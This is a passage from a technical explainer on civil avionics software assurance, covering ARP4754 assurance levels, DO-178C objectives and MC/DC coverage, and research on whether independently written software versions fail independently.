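If the channels share requirements, the engineers must develop those requirements at level A, because one mistake in them can affect both programs. The programs can still have lower levels if separate teams write them, because the teams are less likely to make the same coding error. If the channels also run the same code, the engineers can't justify a lower level for it.

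These levels address only one failure condition. The pilots would also lose control of pitch if the computer and the backup both stopped, which could happen if one error made the monitor disconnect a healthy command channel and another stopped the backup. If the backup is a simple mechanical linkage that engineers can test completely, it counts as level A, and the monitor can stay at level C. But if the backup contains a level C program, both are at level C, which the rule forbids. The manufacturer would then have to raise one of them to level A or both to level B. Each function and item receives the highest level that any of its failure conditions requires.

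### From the 1996 edition to the present

The first edition of ARP4754, which SAE International published in November 1996, already allowed engineers to lower the level of an item if the architecture would contain its errors. Beland reported several problems with the standard and its use. Engineers did not always base the first assignment on a rigorous safety analysis or define which parts of the architecture were supposed to contain an error. The text didn't clearly distinguish losing a function from getting a wrong output, and engineers had trouble separating "independence" from "dissimilarity". They also often linked levels to probabilities improperly.

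A subcommittee rewrote the rules for revision A. It introduced functional failure sets, gave the aircraft's functions their own levels, and replaced the term "reducing" levels with "assigning" levels. SAE International dated the revision 21 December 2010, and the FAA recognised it in September 2011 in AC 20-174, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*.

SAE International published Revision B, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), on 20 December 2023. It refers engineers to ARP4761A, the revised safety assessment standard, for the methods of analysis. EUROCAE (2023) published the European versions of the two standards as ED-79B and ED-135. In July 2026, SAE International published a 42-page supplement, *AIR1258 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

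The FAA still formally recognises revision A of ARP4754, through AC 20-174, which remains active. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* did not include a replacement in late November 2026. In its 2024 circular on system safety, the agency lists ARP4754 without a revision letter and asks readers to use the latest version, but it refers them to AC 20-174 for development assurance. EASA's 2017 amendment also relied on revision A, under its European number, ED-79A. The four authorities' experts, however, worked from revision B, and they report that the authorities recognise ARP4761A.

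### The dispute over credit for architecture

Regulators and manufacturers have argued for years about how far a good architecture should lower the level of the software. A group of certification authorities' software specialists objected to a circulated draft of revision A, saying that two level B items don't easily make a level A function. They worried that applicants would apply the table repeatedly until they reached four level C items. They also seem to have read the draft as endorsing "n-version programming", in which several teams write programs for the same task. According to Beland, the objection to two level B items was a misunderstanding, because engineers would still develop and integrate the function as a whole at level A. The text already prevented repeated reductions, and the committees did not intend to endorse n-version programming.

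Industry made the opposite complaint when EASA proposed its new row of levels. The accompanying text assigned level A wherever a development error could cause a catastrophic condition, without mentioning sets of independent members. Garmin told EASA that this was only half the rule. The avionics maker Thales expected people to stop accepting combinations the standard allows, such as one A with two Cs. Airbus objected to treating a level as a safety objective at all. EASA withdrew the row and the text and adopted wording from Airbus and Thales that refers applicants to the standard and confirms that they can take credit for architecture.

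Manufacturers have a good argument for the credit, because level A work is expensive and a second, different channel can catch an error that level A checks missed. The argument depends on how often separately developed programs contain related errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a level A program has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous error and a level B program has a 3% chance. If the manufacturer runs one level A program in both channels, there is a 1% chance that both contain the error. If it writes two level B programs and their errors are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. Even then, the errors would cause an accident only if they took effect at the same moment. But if a third of the dangerous errors come from a source both teams share, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification, the shared errors alone bring the chance back to 1%.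 Nobody knows the real percentages, although experiments with separately written programs give some idea of how often their errors coincide.

The dispute also concerns whether level A alone is enough. Section 25.1309 forbids single failures that are catastrophic, but the guidance isn't explicit about single development errors. Authorities have interpreted the guidance differently, and manufacturers complained that this made getting one authority's approval accepted by another slow and inefficient. The Certification Management Team's experts concluded that applicants need both "minimization", developing carefully enough that few errors remain, and "tolerance", designing the system so that a remaining error isn't catastrophic.

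On this view, a manufacturer that ran the same level A program in both channels would still have to look for ways to survive an error in that program. For every catastrophic condition, the experts want applicants to identify where one error could defeat the assumed independence. They suggest drawing fault trees for development errors, without probabilities, and adding protection wherever it is feasible and useful.

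The experts accept that complete protection may be impractical for complex systems such as electronic flight controls. The applicant must then explain what remains unprotected and why. It may cite a good service record, a simple design, extra testing or pilot procedures, but the experts count these only as justification for the remaining risk. They set no pass mark and call the assessment "inherently subjective", so they advise manufacturers to discuss it with the authority while they can still change the design.

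## What DO-178C requires of requirements, code and tests

For each software level, DO-178C sets objectives that developers have to show they have met, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. It also describes activities for achieving each objective, but developers may propose different ones if the certification authority agrees. The NASA researcher Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, thinks this freedom may surprise people who know the standard only from academic criticism.

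### From 1982 to the 2011 revision

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 and revised it in 1985. According to EASA, developers graded software as critical, essential or non-essential under the first edition and as level 1, 2 or 3 under the second. RTCA then rewrote the guidance completely. The new edition, DO-178B, appeared in December 1992, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. DO-178B introduced today's five levels, A to E, and tables showing which objectives apply at each level.

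By 2004 developers were using methods that DO-178B did not cover well, and RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to update it. The consultant Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that DO-178B already seemed to strike a good balance between effort and confidence, so the aim was to improve it "without raising the bar". The committee met from March 2005 to November 2011 and produced seven documents:

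| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software |
| DO-278A | Software in ground systems, such as air traffic management |
| DO-248C | Answers to common questions about the two standards above, and reasons for their objectives |
| DO-330 | Qualification of software tools |
| DO-331 | Supplement on development from models, such as diagrams that a tool can simulate or turn into code |
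| DO-332 | Supplement on object-oriented programming |
| DO-333 | Supplement on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software |

A supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for developers who use a particular technique. Because the supplements are separate, the committee could keep the main text independent of any one technology, and later committees can add supplements without revising that text.

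The authorities recognised the new documents in 2013, but companies can still use DO-178B. EASA lets a company develop new software with its existing DO-178B processes if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced software of at least the same level for a certified product, and have not changed significantly. A company that does this can't claim that the software satisfies DO-178C.

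### How the objectives increase with the level

The totals below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. An objective "with independence" requires a check by someone who did not produce the item, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains.

| Level | Objectives | With independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 5 | Plans, high-level requirements, tests against those requirements, control of versions and changes, quality assurance |
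| C | 62 | 8 | Low-level requirements, reviews of design and source code, development standards, statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 21 | Further checks that requirements and design suit the target computer and that developers can verify their work, decision coverage |
| A | 71 | 33 | MC/DC, checks on code that the compiler adds |

Other published counts of the objectives with independence are three lower at every level, with 2 at Level D, 5 at C, 18 at B and 30 at A. The difference may arise because Rapita Systems includes the three objectives on dealing with the certification authority. Both sets of counts increase by 13 from Level C to Level B, which matches the list in Holloway and Graydon.

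The largest step by far is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, developers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but they don't have to show much about how they developed it. Level C also requires reviews of the intermediate stages of development.

Level A adds only two objectives to level B. One requires a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, and the other concerns instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond to anything in the source code. Level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives, including the reviews of test procedures and test results. An engineer who reviews their own test could miss an error caused by misunderstanding the requirement.

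The FAA lists ten tables of objectives for DO-178C. Five concern verification, including one on checking the verification work. The other five cover planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

### From a system requirement to object code

Suppose the systems engineers have worked out how long the aircraft can tolerate a wrong elevator command. They write a system requirement with a time limit, and the software developers turn it in several steps into code for the monitor channel. The numbers in this example are invented.

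| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The computer shall disconnect the command channel from the elevator within 100 milliseconds when the two channels' positions differ by more than 2 degrees. |
| High-level requirement | The monitor program shall order the disconnect relay to open within 60 milliseconds of such a difference appearing. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, the comparison routine shall subtract one position from the other and set the flag "differ" if the result exceeds 2 degrees in either direction. |
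| Source code | `differ = abs(command_pos - monitor_pos) > 2.0;` |
| Executable object code | The processor instructions that a compiler and linker produce from the source code |

The relay takes up to 40 milliseconds to open, so the program has 60 of the 100 milliseconds. If a difference appears just after one comparison, the program detects it 20 milliseconds later and needs at most another 20 to send the order, which leaves 20 to spare.

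High-level requirements describe what the program must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly from them. According to the SW&AEH Task Force, developers may not need separate low-level requirements if the high-level ones are already that detailed.

Developers can introduce errors at any step. They might copy the 100-millisecond limit into the high-level requirement but forget the relay. They might leave "in either direction" out of the low-level requirement, so that the monitor catches commands too far nose-up but misses those too far nose-down. Reviewers therefore compare each step with the one above it.

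DO-178C has seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements. Rushby finds two central aims behind them, which are that the high-level requirements should correctly include everything in the system requirements and that they should include nothing else. Most of the other objectives concern quality. For example, the requirement "disconnect promptly" would fail a review because nobody could verify it. Levels A and B include all seven objectives, level C leaves out compatibility with the target computer, and level D has only three.

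Reviewers also check the source code for errors that could occur in almost any program, such as a division by zero or a counter that runs past its maximum. EASA recommends that developers deal with these during design. For levels A and B, it suggests considering protection that works while the program runs, because analysis beforehand may not be enough.

DO-178B described object code as a result of the coding process, but none of its coding activities included compiling. Pothon explains that DO-178C moved compilation to the integration process, where developers also link the program and load it into the computer. DO-178C also added a detailed examination of the compiler's warnings.

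The developers also record the links between the steps. A reviewer can trace the time limit down to the requirements and lines of code that implement it, and would notice if there were none. The reviewer can also trace a line of code back up to the requirement that explains why it exists. If a programmer had left an old maintenance routine in the monitor program, the reviewer would find no requirement for it.

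Rushby points out that DO-178C is unclear about the direction of tracing in one of these objectives. The objective's title is about tracing high-level requirements to system requirements, which suggests a search for extra high-level requirements. But the explanation describes checking that the system requirements were carried into the high-level ones. The SW&AEH Task Force explicitly asks for tracing in both directions.

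### A requirement that begins in the software

The flight control computer's two channels finish starting up at slightly different times. Their positions therefore disagree briefly even though nothing is wrong, and the monitor would disconnect a healthy command channel. To prevent this, the software developers add a high-level requirement: "The monitor shall ignore differences for three seconds after power-up."

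This is a derived requirement, because it doesn't trace to any system requirement. Rushby calls the name "peculiar", since these are the requirements that nobody derived from the level above. Derived requirements can also arise when the system requirements don't define what should happen in some condition, or specify something the program can't achieve.

Even at level D, the developers must send the requirement to the people responsible for the safety assessment. A safety engineer asks what would happen if the power failed briefly in flight. The computer would restart, and a wrong elevator command could stay connected for three seconds, thirty times the limit. The engineers therefore allow the monitor to ignore differences only while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. They add the amended rule to the system requirements, and the software developers revise their own to match.

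The programmers were unlikely to have caught this alone, because they would have needed to know how the electrical system behaves and how quickly a wrong command becomes dangerous. But the safety engineers can assess only what the developers report, so they might never have heard of the three-second delay if a programmer had treated it as a coding detail and written no requirement for it.

### Tests from requirements, coverage from code

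DO-178C requires testers to base their tests on the requirements. For the monitor, they might set the positions 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees apart and measure how long the program takes to order a disconnection. They also test robustness, for example by sending a position that the elevator couldn't reach. At level D they test only against the high-level requirements, and from level C upwards they also test against the low-level ones. They run at least some tests on the target computer, because errors in timing or in the connections to hardware may not appear elsewhere.

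The expected result of a test must also come from the requirement. If a tester derived it from the code, a wrong program would pass because the test would contain the same error.

Testers then check that the tests cover every requirement. For software at levels A to C, they also run a "structural coverage analysis", which records which parts of the code the tests exercised. Holloway stresses that this analysis is a way to assess tests, not a kind of test, so he thinks anyone who says that level A software needs "MC/DC testing" is either speaking loosely or doesn't understand the standard.

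If the analysis finds code that no test exercised, there are several possible explanations:

- The testers missed part of a requirement. They write another test from that requirement.
- The code does something necessary, but nobody wrote a requirement for it. The developers add the missing requirement, and if it is a derived one, they send it to the safety assessment.
- The code has no purpose. The developers remove it.
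- The code is there deliberately but this aircraft doesn't use it. The developers show that it can't become active by accident.

This analysis could reveal the undocumented three-second delay. If every test waits for the computer to finish starting, the analysis would show that no test ran the code for the delay. The testers would then look for a requirement to test it against and find none.

The measure of coverage depends on the software level:

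- **Level C, statement coverage.** The tests execute every statement in the program at least once.
- **Level B, decision coverage.** The tests also use every entry to and exit from the program and make every decision come out both true and false.
- **Level A, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).** The tests also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the outcome.

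A condition is a single true-or-false question, such as whether the positions differ. A decision is the whole expression the program evaluates, which may join several conditions with "and" and "or".

### MC/DC for one decision

Suppose pilots can also disconnect the command channel by pressing a button. The monitor program orders a disconnection if

(A and B) or C,

where A means that the channels' positions differ by more than 2 degrees, B means that the start-up allowance is not in force, and C means that a pilot is pressing the button. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the name of each test, T stands for true and F for false.

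| Test | Positions differ (A) | Allowance not in force (B) | Button pressed (C) | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Disconnect |
| FTF | False | True | False | Stay connected |
| TFF | True | False | False | Stay connected |
| TFT | True | False | True | Disconnect |

Each condition has a pair of tests in which it alone changes and the result changes too:

- A: TTF and FTF
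- B: TTF and TFF
- C: TFF and TFT

For level B, the testers would need only one test that disconnects the channel and one that doesn't, such as TTF and FTF. Neither test involves the button or the start-up allowance. For level C, TTF alone would execute the instruction that disconnects the channel.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions in a decision. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024. According to Holloway, the committee that wrote DO-178B wanted developers to explore all the logic in level A software but recognised that testing every combination was impractical, so it compromised on MC/DC. The method was adapted from tests of hardware logic, and three aircraft programmes had already applied it to software. By his account, the committee relied on this experience rather than on measurements of how often the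 method finds errors.

### Errors that coverage catches and misses

The errors each criterion would catch can be counted for a single decision with three true-or-false conditions. A truth table gives the decision's result for each of the eight combinations of conditions, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible tables. One is correct, and the other 255 are the possible errors. Each test of a new combination rules out half of the tables that remain.

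Nine simple mistakes that a programmer might plausibly make are to replace an "and" with an "or" or the reverse (two ways), leave out a condition (three ways), reverse a condition (three ways), and put the brackets in the wrong place (one way).

| Criterion | Tests | Wrong truth tables that pass, of 255 | Simple mistakes caught, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TTF | 127 | 3 |
| Decision coverage | TTF, FTF | 63 | 6 |
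| MC/DC | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT | 15 | 8 |
| Every combination | All eight | 0 | 9 |

Any four different tests would leave 15 wrong truth tables, so this count alone doesn't favour MC/DC. Its advantage comes from the pairs of tests. A program that ignored the button would give the same result for TFF and TFT, but the requirement calls for different results, so the program would fail one of the two tests. A poorly chosen set of four may miss such a program. If the button were pressed in all four tests, for example, a program that always disconnected the channel would pass.

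The one simple mistake that MC/DC misses here is

A and (B or C).

With the brackets here, the program gives the required result in all four tests. The tests also achieve full MC/DC for the wrong expression, so the coverage analysis would show no gaps. But the pilots' button works only while the two channels disagree. If both channels calculated the same wrong position, pressing the button would have no effect.

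A different set of four tests would have found the error. If the testers replaced TFT with FTT, in which a pilot presses the button while the channels agree, they would still achieve MC/DC for the correct expression, but the wrong program would stay connected and fail the test. Whether the testers find the error therefore depends on which set they choose. A tester who starts from the requirement for the button would have good reason to try it in normal flight, when the channels agree.

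These counts describe one decision and the smallest sets of tests that meet each criterion, so they aren't detection rates for real programs. Testers who work from requirements usually run many more tests than the minimum. But many errors don't involve "and" or "or". If the programmer typed 20.0 instead of 2.0, tests with differences of 0 and 30 degrees could achieve full MC/DC and pass. The test at 2.1 degrees, which comes from the requirement, would find the error but wouldn't increase the coverage.

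Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot the button, the decision would be just "A and B", and three tests would cover it completely. A test of the button requirement would catch the omission. But if nobody had written that requirement, neither the tests nor the coverage analysis would show that anything was missing.

### Tools

Developers rely on other programs to do much of this work, and those programs can contain errors too. A tool that generates source code from a diagram could insert an error into the monitor. A tool that measures coverage can't insert an error, but it could report that the tests covered a line when they didn't.

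Developers must therefore either check a tool's output by independent means or "qualify" the tool, which means showing that they can trust it for that use. A compiler usually needs no qualification, because testers run the object code it produces. The amount of work depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the software level. EASA lists five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

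| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and developers also skip other work because of its results | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

To skip reviewing the generated source code for a level A program, developers would need to qualify the code generator to TQL-1. The coverage tool would need only TQL-5. DO-330 sets objectives for each qualification level, and Pothon notes that it was written so that other industries could use it too.

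### Why correct software should be safe

DO-178C's stated purpose is to provide a level of confidence in safety, but almost all its objectives concern whether software matches its requirements. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument for why meeting those objectives should give confidence in safety. They wrote it as an "assurance case", in which evidence supports claims and each step has a stated reason. They kept as close as possible to the standard's wording and avoided guessing at reasons it didn't give.

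For level D, the main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two others:

1. The high-level requirements correctly develop the system requirements that the engineers allocated to the software.
2. The executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements.

If both claims are true, the program does what the system requirements specify. It's safe only if those requirements include everything that safety depends on. DO-178C leaves that check to the separate safety assessment, which also has to assess the derived requirements. Holloway and Graydon write that this dependence is so well hidden in the standard's text that some critics seem "totally unaware of it".

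Suppose a wrong elevator command becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds, but the systems engineers specified a limit of 100. The developers could satisfy all 71 objectives and deliver a monitor that always disconnects in 90 milliseconds. The monitor would meet its specification but still be unsafe. Bad requirements have contributed to accidents in service. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve a community whose software developers write their own requirements. They also question whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as aircraft depend on software for more and more functions.

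Level B adds six objectives to the main argument, three on compatibility with the target computer and three on whether developers can verify the requirements, design and code. The main argument for level A consists only of the level B conclusion, and all the differences between the two levels concern confidence. MC/DC, the checks on code that the compiler adds and the twelve extra independent checks give developers more reason to believe claims they already had to support at level B.

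This fits Rushby's argument about fault-free software, in which the additional work at level A should raise the probability that the program has no dangerous errors but doesn't give it any property that a level B program lacks. The reconstruction doesn't show how large the increase is.

Holloway and Graydon asked FAA specialists to review their reconstruction and presented it at conferences, and nobody raised strong doubts that it was faithful to the standard. They found the argument generally reasonable in outline, but concluded that nobody can judge whether its detailed steps are adequate without the records of an actual project. For example, the objective for reviewing the monitor's requirements is worded the same whether the review is careful or superficial. They think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

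### Objectives without stated reasons

Holloway and Graydon often found no explanation of why a group of objectives should be enough, and in the reconstruction the reason given is often just a statement that the objectives are sufficient. At level D, for example, developers have to show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. Level C adds three more objectives for the high-level requirements, and level B adds another. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why level D needs only three of these objectives and level B needs all seven.

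According to Pothon, the committee was assigned to write a rationale for each objective. It planned to finish the rationale early enough to help settle arguments about the main text, but the work took too long. The rationale appeared in DO-248C, and some of it is thin. Holloway reports that it describes statement coverage at level C as "deemed satisfactory" and refers readers to the public literature for standard software engineering.

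Holloway and Graydon attribute the gap to disagreement. Committee members mostly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about why an objective should start at a particular level. The two researchers expected that if they supplied the reasons themselves, every reader would find something to dispute. They suggest that the missing reasons may also explain why manufacturers report different treatment from different assessors.

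To compare aviation's standards with those of other industries, the SW&AEH Task Force needed to know the reasons behind them. For each part of the existing standards, its members asked what developers do, what this should achieve, and why they do it. They turned the answers to the second question into the twenty criteria and the answers to the third into a written rationale for each criterion. For example, one rationale is that coordinating derived requirements with the safety assessment reduces the risk that they will not match the rest of the system or will affect safety unacceptably.

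To decide which expectations should apply at which level, the members also sorted errors into five types. Most of them could occur in the monitor:

- A transformation error occurs when developers turn one description into another, for example if they forget the relay's delay when they write the high-level requirement.
- An emerging or unintended error comes from functions that the system requirements didn't ask for, such as the three-second allowance.
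- A global error is an inconsistency across a set of requirements or source files.
- A local error affects a single element, such as a requirement that nobody can verify.
- An interface error comes from a misunderstanding between two parts, for example if one channel sends degrees and the other expects radians.

They then classified each expectation by whether it directly affects how the software behaves or only adds confidence in the evidence. The task force and the NASA researchers disagree about structural coverage and low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon treat structural coverage as a source of confidence because it shows how thorough the tests were. The task force classifies it as directly affecting the software because it can reveal unintended functions. Holloway and Graydon also placed low-level requirements in the argument about confidence, after several DO-178C experts agreed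 with this choice, while the task force classifies developing them as directly affecting the software.

The task force calls its document a consensus opinion. The written reasons explain what each activity is for but don't include measurements of how well it works. The task force tried out the criteria on one standard from outside aviation, then improved the wording.

The disagreement over coverage could affect a manufacturer that wanted to replace some tests of the monitor with a mathematical proof. If coverage is meant to show that the tests were thorough, a proof that applies to every possible input would make coverage unnecessary. But if it is meant to find unintended functions, the manufacturer would need another way to show that all the code in the program traces to a requirement.

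## Whether different software versions fail independently

Software that satisfies all 71 objectives for level A may still contain an error. For more protection, a manufacturer can have two teams write separate programs, as in the flight control computer's two channels, and compare the results. Suppose each channel's program fails about once in 100,000 hours, which a large test programme could confirm. It is tempting to treat the programs like two pieces of hardware and multiply. The probability that both fail in the same hour would then be

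10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10.

This is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic condition, and nobody would have to run a test for 342,000 years.

Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider this a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware, provided the units have separate enclosures and power supplies and are electrically isolated. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and two programmers can make the same mistake.

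### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether versions fail independently in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They report that advocates of multiple versions expected each version to need less testing than a single program would. One had even suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

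For the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Other researchers had already used the specification, which helped Knight and Leveson remove its ambiguities. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

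Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average probability of failure was 0.0007 per input. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together.

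Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. In a million tests, one program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, so a designer who used it to check the Virginia program would have caught none of that program's failures. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

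Knight and Leveson found 45 errors in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. One program failed 231 times because of this error, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The researchers attribute the error to an incomplete grasp of geometry, not to the specification.

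### Criticism and reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the multi-version method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programming problem was small, that the student programmers had worked casually with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the errors. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

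They pointed out that their programs failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The latest UCLA study had counted identical errors in six programs but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical errors is a poor test of independence, because different errors in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, whereas theirs was six pages and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

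Their best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them. The programmers had followed a method closely related to UCLA's. The group ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also concluded that the programs did not fail independently.

Neither experiment used software developed to aviation standards. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes this as a weakness of the research in general. Developing software to Level A might remove the errors that programs share. But Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may be better at finding errors that only one programmer makes than errors that several make. If so, careful work would leave a larger proportion of shared errors. A 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website is consistent with this. According to Ashmore and colleagues,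 it found that extra versions brought less benefit as the individual programs became more reliable.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They imagine all the programs that different programmers might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

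P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that in one flight hour out of 1,000 the aircraft meets a difficult situation in which 1% of the possible programs would fail, and that no program fails at any other time. The probability that a given program fails in a given hour is 10^-3 × 0.01 = 10^-5, the same as in the opening example. But the probability that the command and monitor programs both fail is 10^-3 × 0.01² = 10^-7, a thousand times higher than the 10^-10 for independent failures. Because the command program fails only in difficult hours, the probability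 that the monitor program fails in the same hour is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000.

This is an average over all pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which each program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the system takes a majority vote. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure probability below 10^-9, but with the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17. If most programs fail on a particular input, adding versions makes a correct majority on that input less likely.

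Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to channels that find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give their formula as

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are difficult for channel A also tend to be difficult for channel B. It can be zero or negative if different inputs are difficult for each channel. This is another reason to give the monitor a different task from the command channel. But engineers typically don't know the covariance for a real pair of channels and can't easily estimate it.

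### Testing for independence

Butler and Finelli show why, at the failure rates aviation requires, a manufacturer can't measure how often its own two programs fail together. Suppose each program fails at 10^-5 per hour and both fail together at 10^-7 per hour. After 100 years of testing, there is about a 92% chance that the testers have never seen the programs fail together. They might well conclude that the programs are independent and claim a joint failure rate of 10^-10 per hour, when the true rate is a thousand times higher.

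The system fails at least as often as its programs fail together. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that joint failures are that rare, which takes as long as testing a single program to that level.

Extrapolating from experiments doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers can observe joint failures only in programs that fail fairly often, like the students' programs. They can show that such programs don't fail independently, but finding that they do would not establish the same for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli saw one remaining hope, that somebody would find a formula that depends only on quantities people can estimate with moderate testing.

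### Dissimilar computers at Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing have both used dissimilar computers without claiming a particular failure rate for the combination. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. According to Ashmore and colleagues, it has two types of flight control computer, built by different manufacturers and using different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, so there are four different programs. If a computer's two channels disagree by more than a threshold for long enough, the system isolates that computer and another takes over.

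Airbus developed the software to the most stringent level then in use and treated dissimilarity as an additional precaution, not as a reason to do less work. DO-178C takes a similar position, because people usually can't measure how different two versions are or how much protection the difference provides.

The precaution protected one A320 against a hardware problem. Its air conditioning failed while both computers of one type contained a component that did not fully meet its temperature requirements. Both computers stopped, and the other type took over. Using several copies of one computer doesn't give this protection. In 2020, for example, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown.

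The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes. The lanes use different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, which require different compilers. Ashmore and colleagues consider that the software itself differs much less than the hardware. On an earlier project, the 7J7, Boeing's separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

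A manufacturer probably cannot avoid this entirely. If the specification is vague, the teams have to ask what it means, and the answers lead them towards the same interpretation. If it is very detailed, as at UCLA, it fixes many of their design choices.

Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that the Airbus fleets had apparently seen no critical failure where dissimilar software was in use, despite massive operational experience. This is encouraging, but the record can't separate the effect of dissimilarity from that of careful development.

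### What a second or third version still gains

Dissimilar versions can be valuable even if their failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure probability fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 600. In the NASA experiment, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30.

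These are averages over many combinations, so they don't tell a manufacturer how well its own combination will perform. Knight and Leveson also complained that researchers had hardly ever checked whether the money would be better spent on more testing or mathematical proof. Cost may matter less now, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people are experimenting with many versions again. However, Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't depend on cost, and some inputs may be difficult for language models too.

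### A simple channel that may be fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby found two probabilities that engineers can justify multiplying. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a much simpler, hard-wired second system can shut down the reactor if the main protection system fails to. Engineers can estimate how often the main system, channel A, fails. The second system, channel B, may be simple enough to have no faults that affect safety.

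If either channel can make the system safe, the argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. Channel B can fail only if it isn't fault-free. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B isn't fault-free.
3. Whether B is fault-free doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the probability that A fails is known, learning that B contains an error doesn't change it.

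The two events in the third step are independent, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not fault-free).

The calculation at the start of this section was wrong because it multiplied the probabilities of two failures on the same input, and a difficult input makes both more likely. In the new formula, only A's failure depends on the input. It doesn't matter whether B's errors affect the same inputs as A's, because the bound holds even if a faulty B fails every time A does.

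For example, suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B contains an error. The bound is 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5, but a particular system can fail more often than once in 100,000 demands. There is a 99% chance that neither B nor the system ever fails, but if B does contain an error, the system could fail as often as once in 1,000 demands.

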